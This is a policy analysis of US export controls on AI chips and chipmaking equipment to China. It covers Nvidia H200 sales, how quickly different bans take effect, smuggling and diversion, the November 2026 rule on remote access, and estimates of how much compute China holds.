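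Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of each company's American allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. It stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

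By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The estimate of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, but a server with eight of them was selling unofficially in China for about $900,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

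CNA also cites a July report that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. This is close to the opposite of what Huang and ITIF hope for. Chinese developers get American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, while Huawei keeps a protected market in which to grow. On these terms, sales make China more capable now and do little to keep it dependent on American chips.

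Supporters of sales can reply that Chinese companies plainly want the chips. The unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in a year, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion. Engineers who use H200s in data centres abroad still write software for Nvidia's platform, so some dependence on Nvidia remains even when the chips never enter China. But the Chinese government limits that dependence. The American bans may have made Beijing this cautious. If so, Khan's plan to keep China as a customer might have worked in 2020 but be too late in 2026.

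### Chips as a bargaining instrument

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, thinks both administrations have made the same mistake. Each treated advanced chips as an asset that Washington could withhold or trade, and neither considered how AI might develop beyond its current capabilities. Allies also suffer, because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around a policy that the president loosens while Congress tries to tighten it.

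The H200 gave Washington little to bargain with because Beijing did not want many of the chips on the terms offered. China could also withhold rare earths. According to NDTV, Xi used them to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to stop a rule that would have brought many more Chinese companies under American restrictions. The controls as a whole still have some bargaining value because China wants them lifted. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, Beijing would like it to lift export controls and Entity List designations.

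Chatham House recommends several layers of control rather than chip controls alone. Governments could set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict who may query advanced models and at what scale, and verify the identity of cloud customers. A developer would find it harder to evade all of these at once than to smuggle chips. But most of the measures work only on data centres and models that the United States and its partners control. A Chinese company with its own chips and model would escape them, so the measures make more sense as an addition to chip controls than as a replacement. Chatham House also expects export controls to remain a key tool.

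CSIS calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and would put more public money into chip research and training engineers. It notes that China produces twice as many research papers on chip design and production as the United States. It also says that American companies that leave the Chinese market reportedly find it harder to follow what their Chinese rivals are doing. Research spending can be combined with controls, as it was in Sullivan's 2022 plan.

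### Adoption across the economy

A country with the best models may gain little from them if its companies and public services hardly use them. Chatham House therefore argues that the AI race is also about who can bring models to market and benefit from them. Many tasks need only a small, specialised model, which developers can train without the most advanced chips. Some sceptics of chip policy compare AI to oil, which they say mostly enriched the countries that built industries on it rather than those that extracted it.

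China seems well placed for this kind of competition. Baptista and Pan report that shipments there of AI chips other than GPUs (graphics processing units, the type that Nvidia makes) rose by nearly 80 per cent in the first half of 2026 to about 1 million. The category includes chips designed for running trained models, and Huawei and three other Chinese companies account for almost all of it. Cheap electricity also helps, because a chip that uses four times as much electricity for the same work costs no more to power where electricity is a quarter of the price.

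But adoption needs compute too, so a country's stock of chips limits how much AI its economy can use. For this reason, someone could accept Chatham House's whole argument about adoption and still support chip controls. The argument is a stronger objection to controls that target only the largest training runs, as the first ones did in 2022. It also raises the possibility that American companies will adopt AI too slowly, which no export rule can fix.

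### Whether the controls feed a race

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls increase the danger of conflict. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If Beijing learns that this is why the United States is holding China back, it has reason to fear coming second. Neither government can be sure how close the other is, so either might consider attacking the other's data centres, by hacking or by force, to prevent a breakthrough. According to the essay, Taiwan is especially exposed because American companies would train such a system on chips made there.

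The essay also argues that the controls block international agreement on AI safety, and that an agreement without China would be worth little. It cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". It recommends regular talks about advanced AI and suggests that looser controls on chips for running models could help build trust. It also recommends admitting Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

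The controls are probably not the main cause of the race. A government that believes AI could bring a decisive advantage will want to be first whether or not it sells chips to its rival. The controls also don't rule out all cooperation. NDTV reported that the two governments had planned AI talks around a summit in September 2026, while most of the controls were in force. Still, Jiang's remarks suggest the controls make an agreement harder to reach. The danger to Taiwan would also grow if Chinese leaders began to expect transformative AI as soon as Amodei does, though Astral Codex Ten's account suggests they do not yet.

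The Cairo Review also raises an objection about timing. It says some supporters now admit that the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage, and it expects artificial general intelligence well before then.

### Too late or irrelevant

A broader form of this objection is that chip policy cannot matter much, whether AI arrives soon or late. If AI arrives within two or three years, existing factories and power stations already determine where the chips will be. TSMC, for example, announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and took about five years to start producing chips there.

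If AI develops gradually and adds, say, 1 to 5 percentage points to yearly growth by 2030, the technology will spread everywhere before any country gains a decisive lead. Buyers will find ways to get chips to wherever they earn the most, and a ban, like a tax, will raise the price without stopping the trade. Adopting AI and having cheap electricity will matter more than who makes the chips.

This dilemma leaves out the years in between. Let *e* be the time a control needs to take effect, *c* the time until China no longer needs the restricted goods, and *T* the time until AI becomes transformative. A control has a chance to matter if:

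*e* < *T* < *c*

Export controls come too late if *T* is shorter than *e*, and China has caught up if *T* is longer than *c*. People who work on chip policy have answered this dilemma by arguing that the controls matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, because China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before then.

The dilemma also leaves out the difference in timing. A new factory takes years to build, but a ban on sales changes who gets the chips that existing factories are already making. A policy that acts like a tax can still do a lot of damage. Restrictions on Russian oil did not stop the trade, but in 2024 and 2025 Russia had to sell its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the international benchmark.

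The claim about gradual progress depends partly on dates, but it also assumes that a country without chips can rent them or pay to use foreign models. Renting gives a developer less control over how it sets up its machines and less certainty about keeping them. The government of the country where the chips are can also cut off access, as the United States began to do in November 2026.

One sceptic who set out the dilemma in 2025 gave up much of it after hearing these replies. The sceptic accepted that renting chips is a worse substitute for owning them than it had seemed, and that restrictions do keep large amounts of compute from Chinese companies. Chips also turned out to be less interchangeable than oil, because buyers cannot reliably check a finished chip for hidden backdoors and so have to care who made it. The sceptic concluded that policy on where to build factories would probably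 not matter much, but that export controls probably would.

The sceptic maintained that controls taking until about 2030 to reduce the supply of chips are too late for anyone who expects the decisive developments by then. The sceptic also maintained that if AI is about to become dangerous, the two countries will need to cooperate to keep it under control, and a fight over hardware makes that harder.

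## How long each kind of control takes to have an effect

The objection that controls cannot work before 2030 applies mainly to chipmaking equipment, according to Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking. In the discussion under the 2025 forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, he expected a ban on finished chips to affect AI models within about two years and a ban on chipmaking equipment to take roughly five.

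### A model of the delay

Grunewald estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips, and then another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. A ban on sales leaves existing chips in place, so the first model to suffer is one that a developer would have trained on chips it can no longer buy. Adding the two stages gives:

Time to effect on new models = 6–12 months + 6–18 months = 12–30 months

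Grunewald rounds this to one or two years. Running existing models requires only the first stage, so a shortage can affect it after 6 to 12 months.

Equipment controls take longer to have an effect because a factory must install new machines and learn to make working chips with them. Grunewald expected equipment controls imposed in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s, which implies a delay of about two to four years. He expected them to affect AI systems one or two years after that. The table applies his estimates to bans imposed in December 2026.

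| Stage | Ban on chip sales | Ban on equipment sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories make fewer or worse chips than they otherwise would | No direct effect | December 2028 to December 2030 |
| Developers have less compute for running models | June to December 2027 | June 2029 to December 2031 |
| New models start to suffer | December 2027 to June 2029 | December 2029 to December 2032 |

These dates are for the first effects and assume that China has no stockpile and no other supplier. The effects then grow. If China's stock of AI chips would have doubled every year, a ban that stopped all additions would leave China with half as much compute after one year as it would have had without the ban, and a quarter as much after two.

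A developer can limit the effect of export controls on its best model by moving chips from serving customers to training. The controls are therefore likely to affect service to customers first, and early evidence fits this. In July 2025 AI Frontiers found that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. But DeepSeek had restricted access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model that year, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. A national lack of chips does not fully explain the shortage, since media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

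As developers use more compute to run models, they have fewer spare chips to move, so a ban on chips takes effect sooner. A ban on chipmaking machines also takes effect sooner when factories are full, because a full factory cannot make up for a missing machine by working its other machines harder. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 that lasts until at least the middle of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

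### Stockpiles and servicing

Chinese companies have usually had time to buy before a control took effect. In June and July 2023 China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Japan's controls began only in late July and the Dutch ones in September, and Dutch companies could deliver on existing licences until the end of the year.

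China kept buying after that, spending a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, as James notes. Some rules covered only named companies, and *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes other Chinese companies aggressively buying advanced lithography machines that the named ones could not. China's share of ASML's system sales then fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which TrendForce (2026) links to both export restrictions and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency.

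The contents of a stockpile determine how long it delays the effect of a ban. A company uses each memory chip once, so a year's supply delays the effect by a year, but a lithography machine can print chips for many years. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to machines that Chinese factories bought from ASML before the restrictions.

But those machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so a government can still restrict them after the sale. In April 2024 the United States was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines already in China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales and servicing of immersion lithography machines for five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and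 give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. James points out that every advanced chip China makes depends on ASML machines already installed there.

A servicing ban could therefore reduce chip output within months, years before a ban on new machines would. The ban would need the allies' support, because Korean parts helped SMIC keep running after American engineers left in 2022. Chinese factories are also preparing for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

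### The lithography ban

The denial of EUV lithography machines is the longest-running major chip control on China, so it is the best test of the equipment estimate. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how the US government stopped the sale. American officials could have blocked it themselves if American parts had made up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value, but an audit found that they did not. The officials instead lobbied the Dutch for months, and in July 2019 they gave the prime minister an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on June 30, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

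Denying SMIC an EUV machine made little difference to what it could produce for the first few years. ASML began shipping its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, and TSMC first used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips commercially in 2020. SMIC had less experience, so a machine delivered in 2019 would probably not have produced such chips before 2022. By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made with older machines, as TSMC had done in 2018.

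Grunewald thinks the lack of EUV was clearly limiting SMIC by 2023, four years after the denial and at the slow end of his estimate. CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at about 50 per cent that year. TSMC had reached 76 per cent on its early 7-nanometre chips in 2017, also without EUV, so some of the difference came from SMIC's inexperience.

The gap was plain by 2026, when the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on SMIC's newest process. The chip packs about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7-nanometre process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that this density is still 38 per cent behind that of Intel's 18A process. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026) adds that one of Apple's low-power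 processor cores does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's main core on less than a quarter of the power. SMIC could in theory match TSMC's 5-nanometre density next, but it would have to print more layers in several passes, and TSMC is already making 2-nanometre chips.

The limits of Chinese factories affected Huawei's AI chips later than its phones. Through shell companies, Huawei obtained about 2.9 million AI processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC, enough for about 1.4 million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. SMIC began producing these dies itself in the third quarter of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, so Huawei may not have depended fully on Chinese factories until 2026, seven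 years after the EUV denial. Illegal purchases of finished chips can therefore delay the effect of an equipment ban well beyond Grunewald's estimate.

### Huawei's phones and the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei's phone business shows that a ban on finished chips can work quickly and then wear off. When the United States cut the company off from advanced foreign chips in 2020, Huawei had stockpiled about two years' supply. Its revenue still fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, because it sold much of its phone business and saved the chips for network equipment and expensive phones. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and its initial target for 2023 was only 30 million.

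On August 29, 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Industry analysts reported that Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, a quarter of its old volume but twice what it had earlier hoped to sell in 2023. The chip cutoff had seriously damaged Huawei within about a year, and the company had begun to recover after three years.

The equipment controls of October 2022 were less than eleven months old when the phone came out, so it is limited evidence of whether they worked, though Chinese state media presented it as proof that American controls had failed. Grunewald estimates that a ban on new machines would not have affected chip output until late 2024 at the earliest. SMIC had also been working on this version of its 7-nanometre process since early 2020. It already owned most of the machines it needed, because factories can sometimes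 reuse more than 90 per cent of their 14-nanometre equipment.

Earlier American rules had let SMIC buy those machines. The presumption of denial set in December 2020 covered only items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres or below. Almost all equipment except EUV machines can also make older chips, so the rule did not apply to it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

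The phone is stronger evidence against officials' hope that losing parts and servicing would quickly push SMIC backwards. Yangtze Memory Technologies did go backwards for a time, according to CSIS, when it had to shelve a new 232-layer memory chip after the United States cut it off from all controlled American goods in December 2022. But by the second quarter of 2026 it was selling 232-layer chips in volume and ranked third in the world by flash memory shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

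### High-bandwidth memory

Grunewald expected controls on high-bandwidth memory to act more slowly than a chip ban but faster than an equipment ban. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, so there are almost two years of evidence.

SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at roughly eight stacks per chip. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* reports that Samsung alone shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and the start of the restrictions. That was enough for 875,000 chips, more than the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in all of 2025, so the month's notice postponed the effect of the restrictions by about a year.

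SemiAnalysis expected the stock of memory to run out by the end of 2025. It thought that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory for computers, could make only enough memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. But IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei must have found other memory. Huawei now uses memory it designed itself, but has not said who makes it. Chinese chip companies also buy memory on the grey market.

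The shortage has raised prices. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that by September 2026 Huawei was asking 20 to 50 per cent more for its coming Ascend 950DT card than it had less than two months earlier. The price of the older 910C card rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan. Memory was scarce everywhere, so the controls do not explain the whole increase. But grey-market memory usually costs Chinese companies several times what foreign buyers pay, and the controls are the obvious reason.

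The memory controls had a visible effect after about a year and a half to two years, which fits Grunewald's estimate, although they raised costs without stopping production. They may soon become less effective. No Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, but CXMT plans to begin limited production of a recent type by the end of 2026 and to expand in 2027. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its stacks work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

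### Sheehan's forecasts four years later

In October 2022 Sheehan forecast the effects of the new rules over three periods. For the first one to three years he expected a "truly devastating impact" on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. He thought China would probably have to go back to older chips as its stockpiles shrank.

Sheehan's forecast was too pessimistic about China. SMIC's chips improved, Chinese companies legally imported about 1 million of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips in 2024, and Huawei obtained dies from TSMC. Sheehan knew about the stockpiles but did not foresee how much China could add to them before allied controls took effect. His forecast might have been more accurate if those controls had begun at the same time as the American ones.

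For the fourth to tenth years, which began in October 2025, he expected deep effects but thought China would start to get equipment and components elsewhere, less from Chinese companies than from foreign ones that removed American parts from their products. Some Japanese and Korean suppliers did take over business that American companies had to give up. But Chinese toolmakers advanced faster than he expected. They supplied 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier.

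American Affairs (2026) says China's ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has begun and expects it to dramatically affect the global technology industry by 2030. This is plausible for machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films, where Chinese suppliers now have more than 40 per cent of their home market. In lithography they had only 18 per cent in 2025, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. In March 2026, senior figures in China's chip industry jointly called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

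Sheehan did not reach a conclusion about the longer run. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates when China might become self-sufficient in lithography by comparing its progress with ASML's. China's 2025 EUV prototype resembles machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips. With the same delay, China would reach that stage in 2037–2039. Counting from the start of each country's EUV programme instead gives 2038–2044. For immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in commercial volume, the two methods give ranges between 2032 and 2038.

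These dates come from the history of one company, ASML, and China could be faster. It knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and has far more state funding than ASML had. AI may also speed up the research. However, China's component suppliers have less experience than ASML's had.

The immersion forecast already looks uncertain. About a month after it came out, Chinese immersion machines reportedly went into production. They can make 7-nanometre chips by printing layers in several passes, and their maker plans about 20 for 2027. If Chinese factories used them in volume by 2029, that would be three years before the earliest date in the forecast. But the machines still need testing, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, and many of their critical parts come from Japan.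 Beijing wants its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would come later.

### Aims two years and ten years ahead

A government that wanted to limit Chinese AI by December 2028 would have to restrict compute that developers already use or are about to buy. Ending existing rentals of foreign chips would act fastest, because those chips are already installed. A ban on chip sales would reduce the compute for running models during 2027 and could affect some new models by the end of 2028. Stricter enforcement of the memory controls might also work in time if CXMT expands slowly. A servicing ban could work in time if the Netherlands and Japan joined quickly and Chinese factories had few spare parts.

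A new ban on equipment sales would come too late for that aim. Grunewald estimates that it would only begin to reduce chip output around December 2028, and machines China has already bought could delay the effect further.

Equipment controls matter most for a goal set for 2036. A chip ban alone weakens as Chinese factories learn to make substitutes, which happened with Huawei's phones within three years. The lack of EUV machines limits how good those substitutes can be, and AI Futures Project's dates suggest that this lack could last through 2036. A ban on immersion machines would mainly limit how many chips China can make, because SMIC needs more of these machines to expand its 7-nanometre production. The ban could have a large effect from about 2029, but China might replace them with its own machines well before 2036.

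## How much computing power the rules left within reach

A ban on chip sales can limit Chinese AI within two or three years only if Chinese companies cannot get the same compute some other way. Since 2022 they have bought chips that Nvidia redesigned to stay below the limits, obtained banned chips through third countries and rented banned chips in foreign data centres. The US government took a year to ban the first redesigned chips and four years to restrict renting.

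Most estimates of computing power use H100-equivalents. Analysts calculate these by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. The unit ignores memory, software and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some of the chips China bought.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule covered only fast chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route in October 2023 by replacing the link speed criterion with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

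In the year between the October 2022 and October 2023 export controls, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to Aqib Zakaria's count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 155,000 H100s. In theory, that is enough for almost five simultaneous three-month training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

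The CSIS figure of 790,000 A800s and H800s would put China's legal purchases far above the top of Zakaria's range. Zakaria's count is probably closer to the true number. He used data from the research group Epoch AI, and the count of legal sales is the part of his estimate he is most confident in, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China.

Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new limits. The 2023 rule restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and created what Mondaq calls a "grey zone" of weaker chips that sellers had to report before shipping. One part of this zone began at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's speed, which gives it a TPP of roughly 2,370. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025 stopped the sales. Their combined speed equals that of only about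 224,000 H100s.

That conversion suits training but understates how useful the H20 is for running models. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The H20 has very fast memory, and Zakaria considers the chip arguably better than the H100 for this work. If each H20 counts as one H100 for running models, the purchases were equivalent to nearly seven times as many H100s as the conversion by calculating speed suggests. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training much more than use, and the H20 was still on sale when reasoning models greatly increased the computing power needed for use.

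Zakaria estimates that China had legally bought the equivalent of 460,000 H100s from foreign companies by early 2026. The US government later reopened legal sales, first for the H20 and then for the H200, but the Chinese government held back many of the purchases.

### Diversion through third countries

Exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to China since 2022. Until November 2026, they could ship them to Malaysia or Singapore without one, unless the buyer was headquartered in China. Some buyers there passed the chips on.

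The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000. After adjusting for undetected cases and for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, it reached about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

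The two calculations' agreement is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what investigators have missed. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have detected a quarter of the diverted compute, though it considers anything from a tenth to four-fifths plausible. Two earlier estimates add limited support. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

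In the largest known case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, as Anthropic notes. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI counts the alleged scheme as up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, close to the total computing power China obtained from the A800 and H800.

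Smuggling also grew as the legal routes narrowed. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, and that their total computing power tripled because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The H20 ban probably contributed. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips during the roughly three months the ban lasted.

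### Renting chips abroad, and Megaspeed

Chinese companies could also use banned chips by renting them abroad instead of importing them. In October 2023 the Bureau forbade exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly cover chips that a Chinese company rented from another owner. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand for rented chips. By May 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models there.

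The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian site ServerNews, gives the amounts behind these shares. The Institute expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 1 million of them rented, and 8.8 million in 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. The rented shares are about 22 and 32 per cent, so "a quarter" rounds up a little. Both forecasts predate the November rule.

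ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third. It puts the rented compute at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies that China has around 6 million in total, well above the Institute's figure. The two sources' estimates of rented compute are closer than their estimates of the total.

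Many rented chips sit in large clusters, so the rented share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only compute that could train the most advanced models. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A control could therefore cover most of the rented supply by reaching a few operators.

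Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to separate renting from diversion. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its data centres, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells and would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has publicly established where they all went, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

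The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive who was allegedly a Chinese spy. Huang disputes the allegation about the executive, and Nvidia's board soon reinstated him. Critics faulted Commerce Secretary Lutnick because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. If Megaspeed did send chips on to China, inspecting what it rented out would have revealed only part of the problem.

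### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau's rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, companies with headquarters in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold in H100s is:

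12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758

The limit is equivalent to 758 H100 chips, and The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the common approximation of 750. With the newer B300, 223 chips are enough to exceed it. A cluster of 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold covers any serious attempt to train a frontier model, as well as many large services that run such a model.

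Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among buildings, because the Bureau counts linked data centres together. Exporters must also find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the exporter knew about the prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the control if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies.

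To limit diversion, the Bureau also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month. This exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents enough compute to Chinese customers.

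Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Earlier in 2026 the Bureau had told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the Bureau has not explained how it will judge applications or what happens if an operator applies in time but gets no answer.

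The Bureau also says that some of this renting was already illegal. In its view, the 2023 rule applied whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and WilmerHale reports that the Bureau wants violators to disclose this voluntarily. On that reading, the rule left Chinese companies free to rent at most half of a data centre's compute after 2023. But the Bureau had not enforced it that way, and operators built the data centres in the meantime.

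Two exceptions could weaken the control. Chips in American data centres fall outside it because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could rent chips at a site in Virginia. Data centres also need no licence if the compute serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content without generating any. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs recommender systems, but it also trains frontier models, and an inspector would have to tell which of the two it was using the chips for.

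A ChinaTalk article estimates how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. Each additional 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to this delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of the rented compute. Exceptions, licences and renting through intermediaries could keep the delay well below six months. The article also predicts a shorter delay in models than in compute, partly because of distillation.

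The rule also restricts Chinese companies' ability to have chips they design made abroad. Previously, factories and packaging companies could certify for themselves that some advanced chips needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to several Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. It is unclear how much compute this will remove.

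The table brings together the main routes by which China obtained American AI chips or their computing power.

| Route | Open from | Closed or restricted | Likely amount in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | October 2022 | October 2023 | 155,000 |
| H20 | October 2023 | April 2025, reopened by Washington in July | 224,000 by speed, perhaps 1.5 million for running models |
| Diversion | Always illegal, large from 2024 | Five more countries need licences from November 2026 | 660,000 by the end of 2025 |
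| Remote access | October 2022 | November 2026 | 1 to 1.2 million in 2026 |

### How Chinese and American compute compare

Zakaria estimated in April 2026 that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. In the companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, his colleague Nick Corvino tried to check this figure by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services need, and also arrived at 2.8 million.

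The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's total depends on his assumption that only 20 per cent of China's computing power was in use at any time. He found that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the rates he considered plausible, from 10 to 30 per cent, would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. China's National Data Administration reports 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the agency counts 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s. An official count of Chinese facilities could reasonably be lower than Corvino's total because it leaves out chips rented abroad.

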